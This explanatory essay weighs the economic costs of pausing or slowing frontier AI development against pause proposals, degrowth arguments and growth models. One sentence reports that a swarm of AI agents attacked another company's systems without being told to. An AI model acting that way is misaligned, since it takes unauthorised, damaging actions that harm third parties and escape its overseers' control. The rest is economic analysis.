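# The economic costs of pausing or slowing advanced AI development

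## What would be slowed, and what counts as a cost

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development is a period in which companies stop training and improving the most capable AI models, either because they have agreed to or because a law requires it. Training and improving these models is usually called frontier development, and a handful of companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. During a pause, firms, public services and households can still adopt existing models, a process that takes years and that economists call diffusion.

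Most people who call for a pause or a slowdown do so because they fear that AI systems will soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. Some think this could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The main economic objection is that advanced AI might make people much richer and healthier, in which case delay would leave them poorer and sicker than they needed to be. A person can hold both views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and also called on the industry to slow down.

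### Four policies under one name

Writers and journalists use the word "pause" loosely, for at least four policies with quite different costs.

Stopping frontier development means nobody trains a model more capable than the best existing one. People keep the models they have and lose the better ones that would have followed. How much they lose depends largely on who stops. OpenAI suspended training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A halt like that at one company costs the public little if competitors carry on, but a worldwide halt leaves people no substitute.

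In a slowdown, which its recent advocates prefer to call pacing, companies continue frontier development but deliberately go more slowly than they could. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take the time to align their models (to make them reliably do what people intend) and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Better models still arrive, but later, so a year of slowdown should cost less than a year of complete pause.

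A company that delays release trains the new model but keeps it from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, suggested this in response to Amodei, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities. Anthropic did something similar when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later estimated that this gave up a large part of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. The public bears a cost while it waits for a withheld model, but the developer can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, so a delayed release might not slow frontier development at all.

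A rule against using AI for some purpose, such as a particular kind of medical decision, slows diffusion, and its cost begins at once because it applies to models people already have. Limits on the sale of advanced chips make both training and everyday use harder in the country that cannot buy them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China because he does not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States. He also opposes a full stop, so we can't infer much about a person's view of a pause from their support for chip restrictions.

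### The proposals

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories not to train systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, and no laboratory paused. According to The Indian Express, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other specialists in AI ethics objected that the letter's supporters worried about hypothetical future threats and ignored existing misuse of AI.

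The longest delay now under discussion is ten years. It comes from *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Under the scenario's policy, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, whereas the AI Futures Project writes that it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend the plan but do not expect governments to carry it out. They present the effects they describe, including the economic ones, as predictions of what would follow if governments did.

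Plan A combines a stop with a slowdown. The Japanese outlet ITmedia gives the timeline in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*. In 2029 the two governments halt the development of new models, while existing ones stay in use. Most countries join a consortium by 2030. From 2030 to 2035 companies may extend the use of AI but may not take its abilities past the level of top human experts. That ceiling stays in place until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest systems and verify that they are safe. Governments relax the limits only after that. The full halt takes up a small part of the decade, a couple of years according to *View*, a Semafor column on the plan. The economy in the scenario keeps growing, and by 2035 AI replaces about 85 percent of human labor and output grows by about 100 percent a year.

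Later in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They observed that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a common slowdown would need. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately reported that the signatories want the ability to slow development but have not yet asked anyone to use it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this distinction, along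 with the choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", allowed people with very different views to sign. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. The request itself would cost almost nothing in lost growth, and any sizeable cost would come from a later decision to use the tools.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and asked for slower gains in capability now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries,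 and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least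 six weeks. Tech Trenches complains, with some justification, that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one.

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the second reason concerns forgone growth and health. The worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear if every country stopped together, so Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favor a pause that included all the relevant parties. Until he answers, readers can infer little from his position about how large he thinks the economic cost would be.

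The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which welcomed the waiting period but argued that many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead over China would allow. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China proved determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

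### Income that never arrives

The cost of a pause is mostly an opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they do not take an available option. Wages need not fall when a pause begins, but people would later miss out on income, medicines and services they would otherwise have had. A pause may also cause direct losses, for instance to investors who paid for data centers in the expectation of new models, and these need to be counted separately. Opportunity costs are real, though they are easy to overlook and hard to measure. If a pause delays a cure by a year, a patient who dies of the disease during that year loses years of life, even though no one took away an existing treatment.

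Economists measure the cost of a pause against counterfactual growth, the growth that would have occurred without the pause, which no one can observe. If a pause delays a period of faster growth by two years and the economy then follows the same path as before, output stays two years behind where it would have been but grows just as fast. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a change in the growth rate itself, which could happen if a temporary halt led to permanent restrictions or if research teams broke up and did not re-form. The gap from a growth effect widens every year, so over a long period even a small one can outweigh a large level effect.

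These calculations usually give less weight to later benefits, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. Suppose AI would bring someone a $1,000 benefit in ten years, and a pause delays it by two years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is worth $744 today without the pause and $701 with it, so the delay costs $43 even though the full benefit still arrives. At 1 percent, the values are $905 and $887, and the delay costs about $18. A higher discount rate makes this delay more expensive, but it also shrinks losses in the distant future, including the loss of all later generations in an extinction. Writers can therefore strongly influence their conclusions by choosing a rate, before they consider any evidence about AI.

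Comparing health with income requires a common unit. The value of a statistical life-year is the amount of money people give up for one more expected year of life. Economists infer it from choices such as accepting lower pay for a safer job. It doesn't put a price on any particular person. It tends to rise with income because richer people can spend more on safety. Extra income matters less to people the more they already have, and the curvature of utility measures how fast its value falls. Curvature also measures how strongly people dislike risk. If it is high, a tenfold rise in income makes a comfortable household much less than ten times as well off, so a gamble with everyone's survival looks worse. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the gains from AI.

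Degrowth often comes up in arguments about the cost of a pause, but it differs from all of these proposals. Its academic proponents define it as a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries for ecological and social ends. They distinguish it from a recession, which is unplanned. Post-growth is the wider family of views that economic policy should not aim at growth as such. The sponsors of the AI proposals have other aims. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and he described avoiding the risks as a condition of enjoying the growth.

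### What an estimate has to state

An estimate of the cost of a pause means little without stated assumptions about how fast the economy would have grown otherwise, what exactly would stop, and for how long.

The estimated cost of a pause depends heavily on how fast the economy is assumed to grow without one. If it would have grown 2 percent a year, falling two years behind leaves income about 4 percent lower than it would have been. If it would have grown 20 percent a year, the same delay leaves income about 31 percent lower. People who disagree about the cost of a pause often do so because they disagree about what AI would have done for the economy.

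The economic cost depends on which activities stop, because existing models can still raise output. An economist who treats Plan A as a ten-year ban on AI would count a great deal of production as lost even though it takes place in the scenario.

The delay a measure causes rarely equals the time the measure lasts. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period, he estimates, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty,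 and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, on his numbers, counting Anthropic's postponement as six weeks of lost progress would overstate the delay more than tenfold.

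## The claim that pausing AI amounts to degrowth

A pause could have effects similar to degrowth even if supporters such as Kokotajlo don't want degrowth. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argues along these lines in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), though he does not use the word "degrowth". He published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI. It addresses people who say they favor technology and economic growth in general but make an exception for AI because they consider its risks unique. He thinks this exception will eventually cover almost everything.

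### AI as the source of nearly all growth

Barnett's argument concerns AI that can replace human workers rather than merely help them. He writes that, according to simple growth models, such AI would raise growth rates tenfold or more, for example from 2 percent a year to 20 percent. In these models, a shortage of workers and researchers normally limits growth, and firms could relieve it by buying more chips and running more copies of an AI. If the models are right, AI will eventually drive the vast majority of innovation and of improvements in living standards. Barnett infers that stopping AI would then be like halting technology as a whole, because it would remove the source of nearly all growth. He concludes that people who want to stop AI cannot credibly call themselves pro-growth.

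He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but halting it would have threatened progress in most of the others. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks of AI as one more product, because a person in 1880 who valued electricity only for lamps would have missed most of what it later did.

The comparison with halting electricity in 1880 is less convincing as a description of what a pause would stop. Hardly anyone had electricity then (Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882), so a halt would have kept people from using it as well as from improving it. A pause in frontier development would leave existing AI models in use. A closer parallel would be a freeze on the design of generators and motors while firms kept wiring factories and homes. Such a freeze would have cost a great deal in 1880,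 when engineers still had to learn how to send power over long distances, and much less in 1920. The cost of a freeze on AI similarly depends on how much of AI's value lies in models that nobody has built yet.

A reader commented under the essay that growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level. Barnett replied that he was very skeptical. As he understands it, most pause advocates want to limit the supply of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI models, and he argued that scarcer chips would also make it more expensive to train robots. He is right that a limit on chips would restrict more than a limit on training the most capable models, so his argument is stronger against a pause that limits chips than against one that limits only such training.

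The electricity comparison also makes it easy to forget how long a pause lasts. A three-year halt that began in 1880 would have delayed electricity by up to three years, but readers will probably picture a world without it.

Even if AI supplied all economic growth, a person could consistently favor growth and oppose this way of getting it. Suppose a town depends on a single factory, and engineers think the boiler may explode. The town's dependence makes closing the factory very expensive, but it has no bearing on whether the boiler is safe. A reader of an earlier version of Barnett's essay argued similarly that a pause would probably slow the growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), but that people should accept a lower GDP if the pause notably reduces the chance that everyone dies.

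Barnett replies that earlier technologies also destroyed the world as people knew it, and that the world would go on after humanity if artificial successors lived in it. His conclusion depends on this moral claim. Without it, his argument about growth shows only that the exception for AI is expensive.

### The comparison in reverse

In 2024 another contributor to the forum compared a pause with degrowth for the opposite purpose. This writer was baffled that effective altruists often take a pause seriously but dismiss degrowth. Opponents of a pause say that AI development is good and that nobody could stop it anyway. The writer complained that effective altruists say the same two things about economic growth in rich countries. Degrowth scholars have reasons to expect that continued growth will lead to ecological collapse, which could count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.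 The writer argued that effective altruists had failed to examine degrowth, but did not claim to know whether it was desirable. A search of the forum returned 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI".

One person replied that two arguments can have the same form while their premises differ greatly in quality. Someone can consistently believe that a pause is feasible and desirable and that degrowth is neither. Almost all the difficulty is in finding out which premises are true, and facts about climate policy say little about whether governments could pause AI. This seems right, and it weakens the objection that a pause is "degrowth". Even if degrowth is a bad policy because ecological collapse is unlikely, a pause could be a good one because an AI catastrophe is likely.

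Another commenter thought the arguments for degrowth and for pausing AI rested on different premises. They considered climate change very unlikely to cause a literal existential catastrophe, and expected ordinary technical progress and policy changes to lead to clean energy. They thought degrowth would probably kill many more people than it saved. AI, however, seemed to them to pose a large existential risk that a pause would meaningfully reduce.

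The same commenter thought a pause would be much easier to achieve politically than degrowth, because people mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. Degrowth takes away something they already have, whereas a pause asks them to forgo progress they have not yet had. The commenter also said that if they put the chance of doom from climate change above 10 percent, with about twelve years to go, they would favor degrowth policies that seemed likely to lower it. Few people in these debates name such a threshold, and naming one largely answers the original complaint. A person who applied the same rule to both cases and thought the risk from AI was tiny would have to reject a pause.

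The post's author liked the point about loss aversion but held that effective altruists should support degrowth if the danger was great enough, even if it was hard to achieve. The author also wrote that the danger was wider than climate change, because humanity is in dangerous territory on most of the planetary boundaries, the limits scientists have proposed for pressures such as land conversion and nutrient pollution.

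Another dispute was about poverty. A critic calculated that sharing the world's income equally would give each person about $10,000 a year, less than the official US poverty line, and said that degrowth seemed to embrace a world in which everyone lived at that level. Defenders replied that this misrepresented the proposal, and the academic literature mostly supports them. In *A response to the Financial Times*, the economist Timothée Parrique writes that degrowth should apply only to those who already have enough, starting with the most privileged.

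The effects of degrowth depend heavily on which countries take part. *Modeling transformational policy pathways on low growth and negative growth scenarios* (Moyer, 2023) simulated degrowth to the year 2100, both worldwide and in rich countries alone. When output shrank everywhere, cumulative carbon emissions fell by 45 percent, but extreme poverty rose by 15 percentage points, even with large cash transfers to the poor and much less inequality. When output shrank only in rich countries, long-term global development did not suffer dramatically. A commenter who cited these results added that shrinking only rich countries' economies does little for the climate.

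A worldwide pause in AI would be less selective than degrowth because it could not exempt poor countries. Degrowth scholars would let those countries keep growing. During a pause, poor countries too would go without medicines that AI would have helped to discover and cheap AI doctors that companies would have built. People there would lose nothing they now have, but they might have the most to gain from what is delayed.

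### What degrowth scholars want to shrink

Critics often describe degrowth as a plan to reduce GDP, which most of its academic proponents deny. Li, Keyßer and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated assessment modelling of degrowth scenarios for Australia*, propose fairly cutting the kinds of production that people need least until the economy stays within planetary boundaries. They argue that rich countries can support good lives without more total output if they reduce inequality, ensure living wages, shorten the working week and guarantee public services. Kikstra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Downscaling down under*, write that degrowth does not aim to reduce GDP, although lower GDP is a possible outcome. Parrique says degrowth scholars do assume that overall economic activity will shrink, because there are so many unessential and unsustainable goods to phase out.

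Proponents of degrowth and of a pause therefore both see lower output as a side effect, and the difference in their aims is subtler than it first appears. Degrowth advocates want particular existing activities to stop, and they think ending them is good in itself or directly relieves pressure on the environment. *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways* (Keyßer and Lenzen, 2021) models a shrinking world economy to examine whether the world could limit warming to 1.5 °C without controversial methods of removing carbon from the air or unprecedented technological change. In its scenarios, lower production reduces energy use and therefore emissions. A smaller economy does nothing to make AI safe, however, and supporters of a pause want time for safety research and negotiation. They would gladly have the growth as well if they could get it safely.

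Kokotajlo's Plan A would slow AI development, but it isn't meant to shrink the economy. In its scenario, only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s and machines produce far more than people do today, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post that summarizes it. The Semafor columnist who interviewed Kokotajlo concluded that AI safety and rapid growth "can be the same thing". People could still forgo a lot of income under the plan, because an economy can grow very fast during a slowdown and still be much smaller than it would have been without one. The growth in Plan A is also a forecast by the people who recommend the plan.

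Some post-growth scholars do connect restricting AI with moving away from growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy whose goal is endless growth. "The opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself," they write, reversing the usual objection that a pause would sacrifice growth. They expect the risks to be lower in a post-growth economy, because companies would face less pressure to race each other for profit and governments would share the benefits more widely. They want caps on resource use, perhaps including limits on data centers' energy use and on the computing power available for AI. They also want developers to favor AI that people use as a tool over AI that acts on its own.

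Companies train models to follow instructions and complete tasks, and a country's desire for a higher GDP does not enter the training process. This weakens O'Neill and colleagues' claim that developers in a growth-oriented economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. Their point about competition between companies is stronger, and Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also blame competition for the speed of development. Limits on computing power would slow frontier development too, so a post-growth government and a government worried about extinction might pass some of the same laws. But O'Neill and colleagues do not include a halt in their policy roadmap, and they want AI to take over work people dislike, such as data entry and hazardous labor.

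### A three-year pause in figures

A simple example shows how much income a pause might cost and how that compares with degrowth. Suppose an economy produces 100 today. A pause in frontier development holds its growth to 2 percent a year for three of the next ten years, and it grows as fast in the other seven as it would have without the pause.

| Yearly growth without a pause | Output after ten years, no pause | Output after ten years, three-year pause | Shortfall | Extra years needed to catch up |
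|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 155 | 144 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 259 | 207 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1,379 | 666 | 52% | 2.8 |

The last column shows how long after year ten the paused economy takes to reach the output it would have had in year ten without the pause. This is always less than three years, because the economy still grows a little during the pause.

The percentage shortfall depends only on the three years of the pause. If growth would otherwise have been 10 percent, output grows by 2 percent instead in each of those years, which leaves it at about 80 percent of what it would have been. It is still at about 80 percent in year 20 and in year 50, so this is a level effect.

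Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. Growth might be faster than 2 percent during the pause, as the reader who disagreed with Barnett expects. If it were 5 percent, the shortfall in the 10 percent economy would be 13 percent instead of 20. After the pause, growth could be slower than its old rate, or faster for a while if researchers had accumulated chips and ideas they were not allowed to use.

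Now suppose the same economy shrinks by 1 percent a year under degrowth. After ten years it produces 90. Had it grown 2 percent a year instead, it would have produced 122, so the shortfall is 26 percent. A three-year pause forgoes the same share of income if growth without the pause would have been a little under 13 percent a year. The pause costs proportionally less than this mild form of degrowth only if growth would have been slower than that.

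Published degrowth scenarios can be much harsher. Kikstra and colleagues studied Australia with an integrated assessment model, which links the economy to energy use and emissions. Modelers normally assume that people are always better off when they consume more, so output in these models always grows. Li and colleagues had instead assumed that wellbeing peaks at some level of consumption per person and then declines, so the simulated economy settles near that peak. Kikstra's team tested peaks from $10,000 to $70,000 a year, in 2005 US dollars, combined with several climate policies. Over the first two decades, annual GDP growth ranged from 3.0 percent in the baseline to -5.3 percent with the lowest peak.

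If output fell by a steady 5.3 percent a year, it would drop from 100 to 58 in ten years, 57 percent below the baseline of 134. That shortfall is close to the 52 percent that would be lost to a three-year pause if growth would otherwise have been 30 percent. Anyone who expects explosive growth from AI therefore has good reason to say that even a short pause would mean losing income on the scale of severe degrowth. But Australia in the degrowth scenario would produce little more than half of what it does today, whereas the paused economy would produce more than six times as much as today.

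A yearly decline of 5.3 percent does not fairly represent what degrowth scholars recommend. Kikstra and colleagues call their scenarios "lower-growth" because the model has only one sector and cuts all production alike. It cannot reduce less-necessary goods while protecting hospitals, which is the point of degrowth. They included the scenario with the lowest peak to explore a range. In a milder case, with GDP per person roughly constant, Australia would need to add about 40 percent less solar and wind power by mid-century than in the baseline. Degrowth scholars think benefits of this kind justify the lost output.

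### Income people have and income they expect

The commenter who appealed to loss aversion explained why voters would resent degrowth more than a pause, but did not show that degrowth costs more, since forgone income is also a real cost. A separate reason to think degrowth costs more is that extra income matters less to richer people. Degrowth takes income from people at or below their present standard of living, while the pause withholds it from people who have already become much richer.

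Whether the pause or degrowth is worse for people can depend on the curvature of utility. Two of the cases above illustrate this, using income in year ten: the pause in an economy that would have grown 30 percent a year, and degrowth at minus 1 percent in an economy that would have grown 2 percent. With a curvature of 1, a given percentage loss is equally bad at every level of income, so the pause reduces wellbeing about 2.4 times as much as degrowth does. With a curvature of 2, degrowth reduces wellbeing about 3.7 times as much as the pause does. Economists use values in this range and above it, so we cannot tell from the growth figures alone which policy is worse.

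The claim that a pause would make nobody poorer than today is also true only on average. Some of the people who build data centers would lose their jobs, for example. If a pause caused a recession, it would reduce current incomes as well as forgo future gains, and the comparison with degrowth would be fairer. The distinction between losing income and forgoing gains matters least to patients who would die waiting for a delayed cure.

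### A pause that does not end

Degrowth scholars do not expect rich countries to return to their old growth path once they have reached a sustainable level of production. A pause is supposed to end, but governments might find it hard to lift. Barnett made this point in an earlier essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He was quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief pause and worried more about one that became permanent. His precedents include the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty later made permanent, and many countries' bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. He writes that it is unclear whether governments will ever lift these bans unless they become impossible to enforce.

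The nuclear case supports him less than he suggests. The original moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty. That is better evidence that a pause without a binding agreement can end too soon. The bans on cloning are closer to what he fears, but few companies lost large profits because of them. A ban on frontier AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, and they would press governments to end it.

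If a pause did become permanent, the forgone income would keep growing. An economy that starts at 100 and is held to 2 percent annual growth produces 122 after ten years, 53 percent less than it would have at 10 percent growth. After thirty years it produces 181, and the shortfall is 90 percent. That is an enormous loss compared with what AI might have delivered, and Barnett's talk of halting technology fits this case best. Even so, rich countries have grown by roughly 2 percent a year in recent decades, and few people would call that degrowth.

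Legislators can reduce the danger by writing into the law an end date, or a condition for resuming development that a company could realistically meet. Amodei's waiting period would expire after 60 to 90 days. A ban that lasts until scientists agree that advanced AI is safe might never end, because some may never agree.

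## How much growth advanced AI would add

A pause cannot cost more growth than AI would have added, and economists disagree widely about how much that is. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The tenfold acceleration in Barnett's argument is near the top of that range. Economists at both ends use much the same equations and disagree mostly about a few of the inputs.

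### Machines in place of workers

A firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. A construction company with ten drivers gets little from an eleventh excavator. Economists describe how far machines can make up for missing workers with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one is:

Y = A [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

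Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and chips), L is labor, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The most important parameter here is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital when labor becomes relatively more expensive. Because σ stays the same however much capital the economy has, economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

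Suppose that α is one third, that capital and labor both start at 1, and that capital then grows a hundredfold while the workforce and technology stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 49 percent, and adding more capital could never raise it by more than 50 percent, because there are too few workers. With an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), output rises 4.6-fold. Output has no ceiling in this case, but each extra machine adds less than the one before, so growth from investment alone fades. With an elasticity of 2, output rises 16-fold, and if people save enough, investment can keep the economy growing indefinitely without more workers or better technology.

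The argument for very fast growth is that AI would move the economy from an elasticity below one to an elasticity well above it. When AI can do a task, firms buy chips or robots instead of hiring people. People can invest the income from the extra output in more chips and robots. Workers move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. If AI becomes able to do those tasks too, the limit disappears, and the economy can grow as fast as firms can build machines.

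In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say they think advanced AI could raise output growth toward the growth rate of general-purpose computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year, because a country can add computing power much faster than it can add people, whose brains can't be copied. The figure applies only once AI can do every economically valuable task better than humans, including physical ones, and firms have put it to work. They also assume that energy and other hardware never run short, and they call the possibilities of both faster and slower growth highly speculative. The paper is mainly about how much extinction risk people should accept for such growth.

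Once labor no longer limits production, the growth rate is roughly the share of output that people invest, times the output each dollar of capital yields in a year, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year, roughly as in rich countries today, the economy grows about 3 percent. To grow 20 percent, it would need a dollar of output from each dollar of capital, about three times as much as today. If chips became obsolete so quickly that 20 percent of capital wore out each year, the economy would grow only 5 percent even with that higher yield. Growiec and Prettner reach higher rates partly because the same money buys more computing power every year.

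Very fast growth could leave most workers worse off. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham (2025) summarizes in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, full automation within 20 years raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18 percent a year, while wages fall by about 85 percent. The owners of machines receive the gains unless governments redistribute them. A GDP forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary household would lose from a delay.

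### Tasks that hold up the rest

AI may become very good at some tasks long before it can do all of them. Suppose these tasks make up 20 percent of the economy's costs, and AI makes them twice as productive. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, producing what used to cost $100 now takes $10 of the improved tasks and $80 of everything else. The same resources can then produce 100/90 as much, or about 11 percent more. Even if AI did the improved tasks at no cost, the other $80 would still be needed, so output could rise by at most 25 percent.

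Output rises more if people can shift toward whatever has become cheaper. In the Cobb-Douglas case, doubling productivity in these tasks raises output by 15 percent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). The table extends the example to larger improvements and other elasticities, assuming workers and capital can move freely between tasks.

| Productivity of the improved tasks | Tasks cannot replace one another | Elasticity 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (1) | Elasticity 2 |
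|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +11% | +13% | +15% | +20% |
| 10 times | +22% | +34% | +58% | +180% |
| 100 times | +25% | +49% | +151% | +1,980% |
| Unlimited | +25% | +56% | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity makes little difference when productivity only doubles, so economists who disagree completely about the effects of superintelligence can still agree about those of a modest AI tool.

*From AI boom to economic bust*, a skeptical opinion piece in the Korea Times, uses similar numbers. Its author, who leads a research group at Oxford, writes that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, total output would rise by "only 20 percent". That estimate is generous because it values the extra legal work and banking at their old prices, and doubling the supply would lower those prices unless people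 wanted much more of both. More usual assumptions give 11 to 15 percent. Yet a 20 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the growth rate of the United States. The author is right that growth would then fall back, because the gain would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

The share of tasks that AI can do matters as much as the elasticity. If AI did, for free, the tasks that account for 80 percent of costs, output could rise fivefold even if no task could replace another. If that took 20 years, growth would average over 8 percent a year from this source alone. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on child care, elderly care, construction and hospitality, which the Korea Times author expects AI to affect little. Someone who expects capable robots soon will think these sectors are only a temporary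 bottleneck.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls bottlenecks of this kind weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a single failed seal destroyed in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, despite electricity and computers. He still thinks AI could well speed up growth, but expects weak links to make the acceleration slower than the technology alone would suggest.

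In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti measured how automation contributed to American growth over the past 70 years. They found that machines had improved much faster than workers, so each task began to improve faster once machines took it over. They then simulated a future in which AI gradually automates both production and research. They assumed an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which means that slow progress on some tasks holds back total output. In their simulations, growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

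In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey praises Jones and Tonetti's work as a measurement of past automation but doubts that it will change optimists' minds, since nothing in their model is specific to AI. The objection has force because Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model on decades in which each machine did a narrow job, while optimists expect AI to learn most jobs at once. That dispute is about the speed of automation, so better evidence about how readily tasks can replace one another would not settle it.

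Speed also explains how growth could be very high for a few years even if the weak-links argument is right. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in GATE, the research institute's simulation, can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Even if no task could substitute for another, output could still rise by 43 percent if tasks making up 30 percent of costs became free. If this happened within two years, growth would average nearly 20 percent a year and then stop.

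### Ideas that produce more ideas

Investment alone has never given rich countries lasting growth. They have also needed better technology, which comes from research. Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

A is again the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each 1% improvement in technology is harder to achieve than the last. A country then needs ever more researchers to keep technology growing at a steady rate, but its population limits how many it can have.

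AI that can do research would remove this limit, because better technology would provide more researchers. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas raise output, people use the output to build more AI systems, and these systems find more ideas. He argues that growth accelerated before 1880 because of a similar loop, in which ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. He expects AI to make growth accelerate again.

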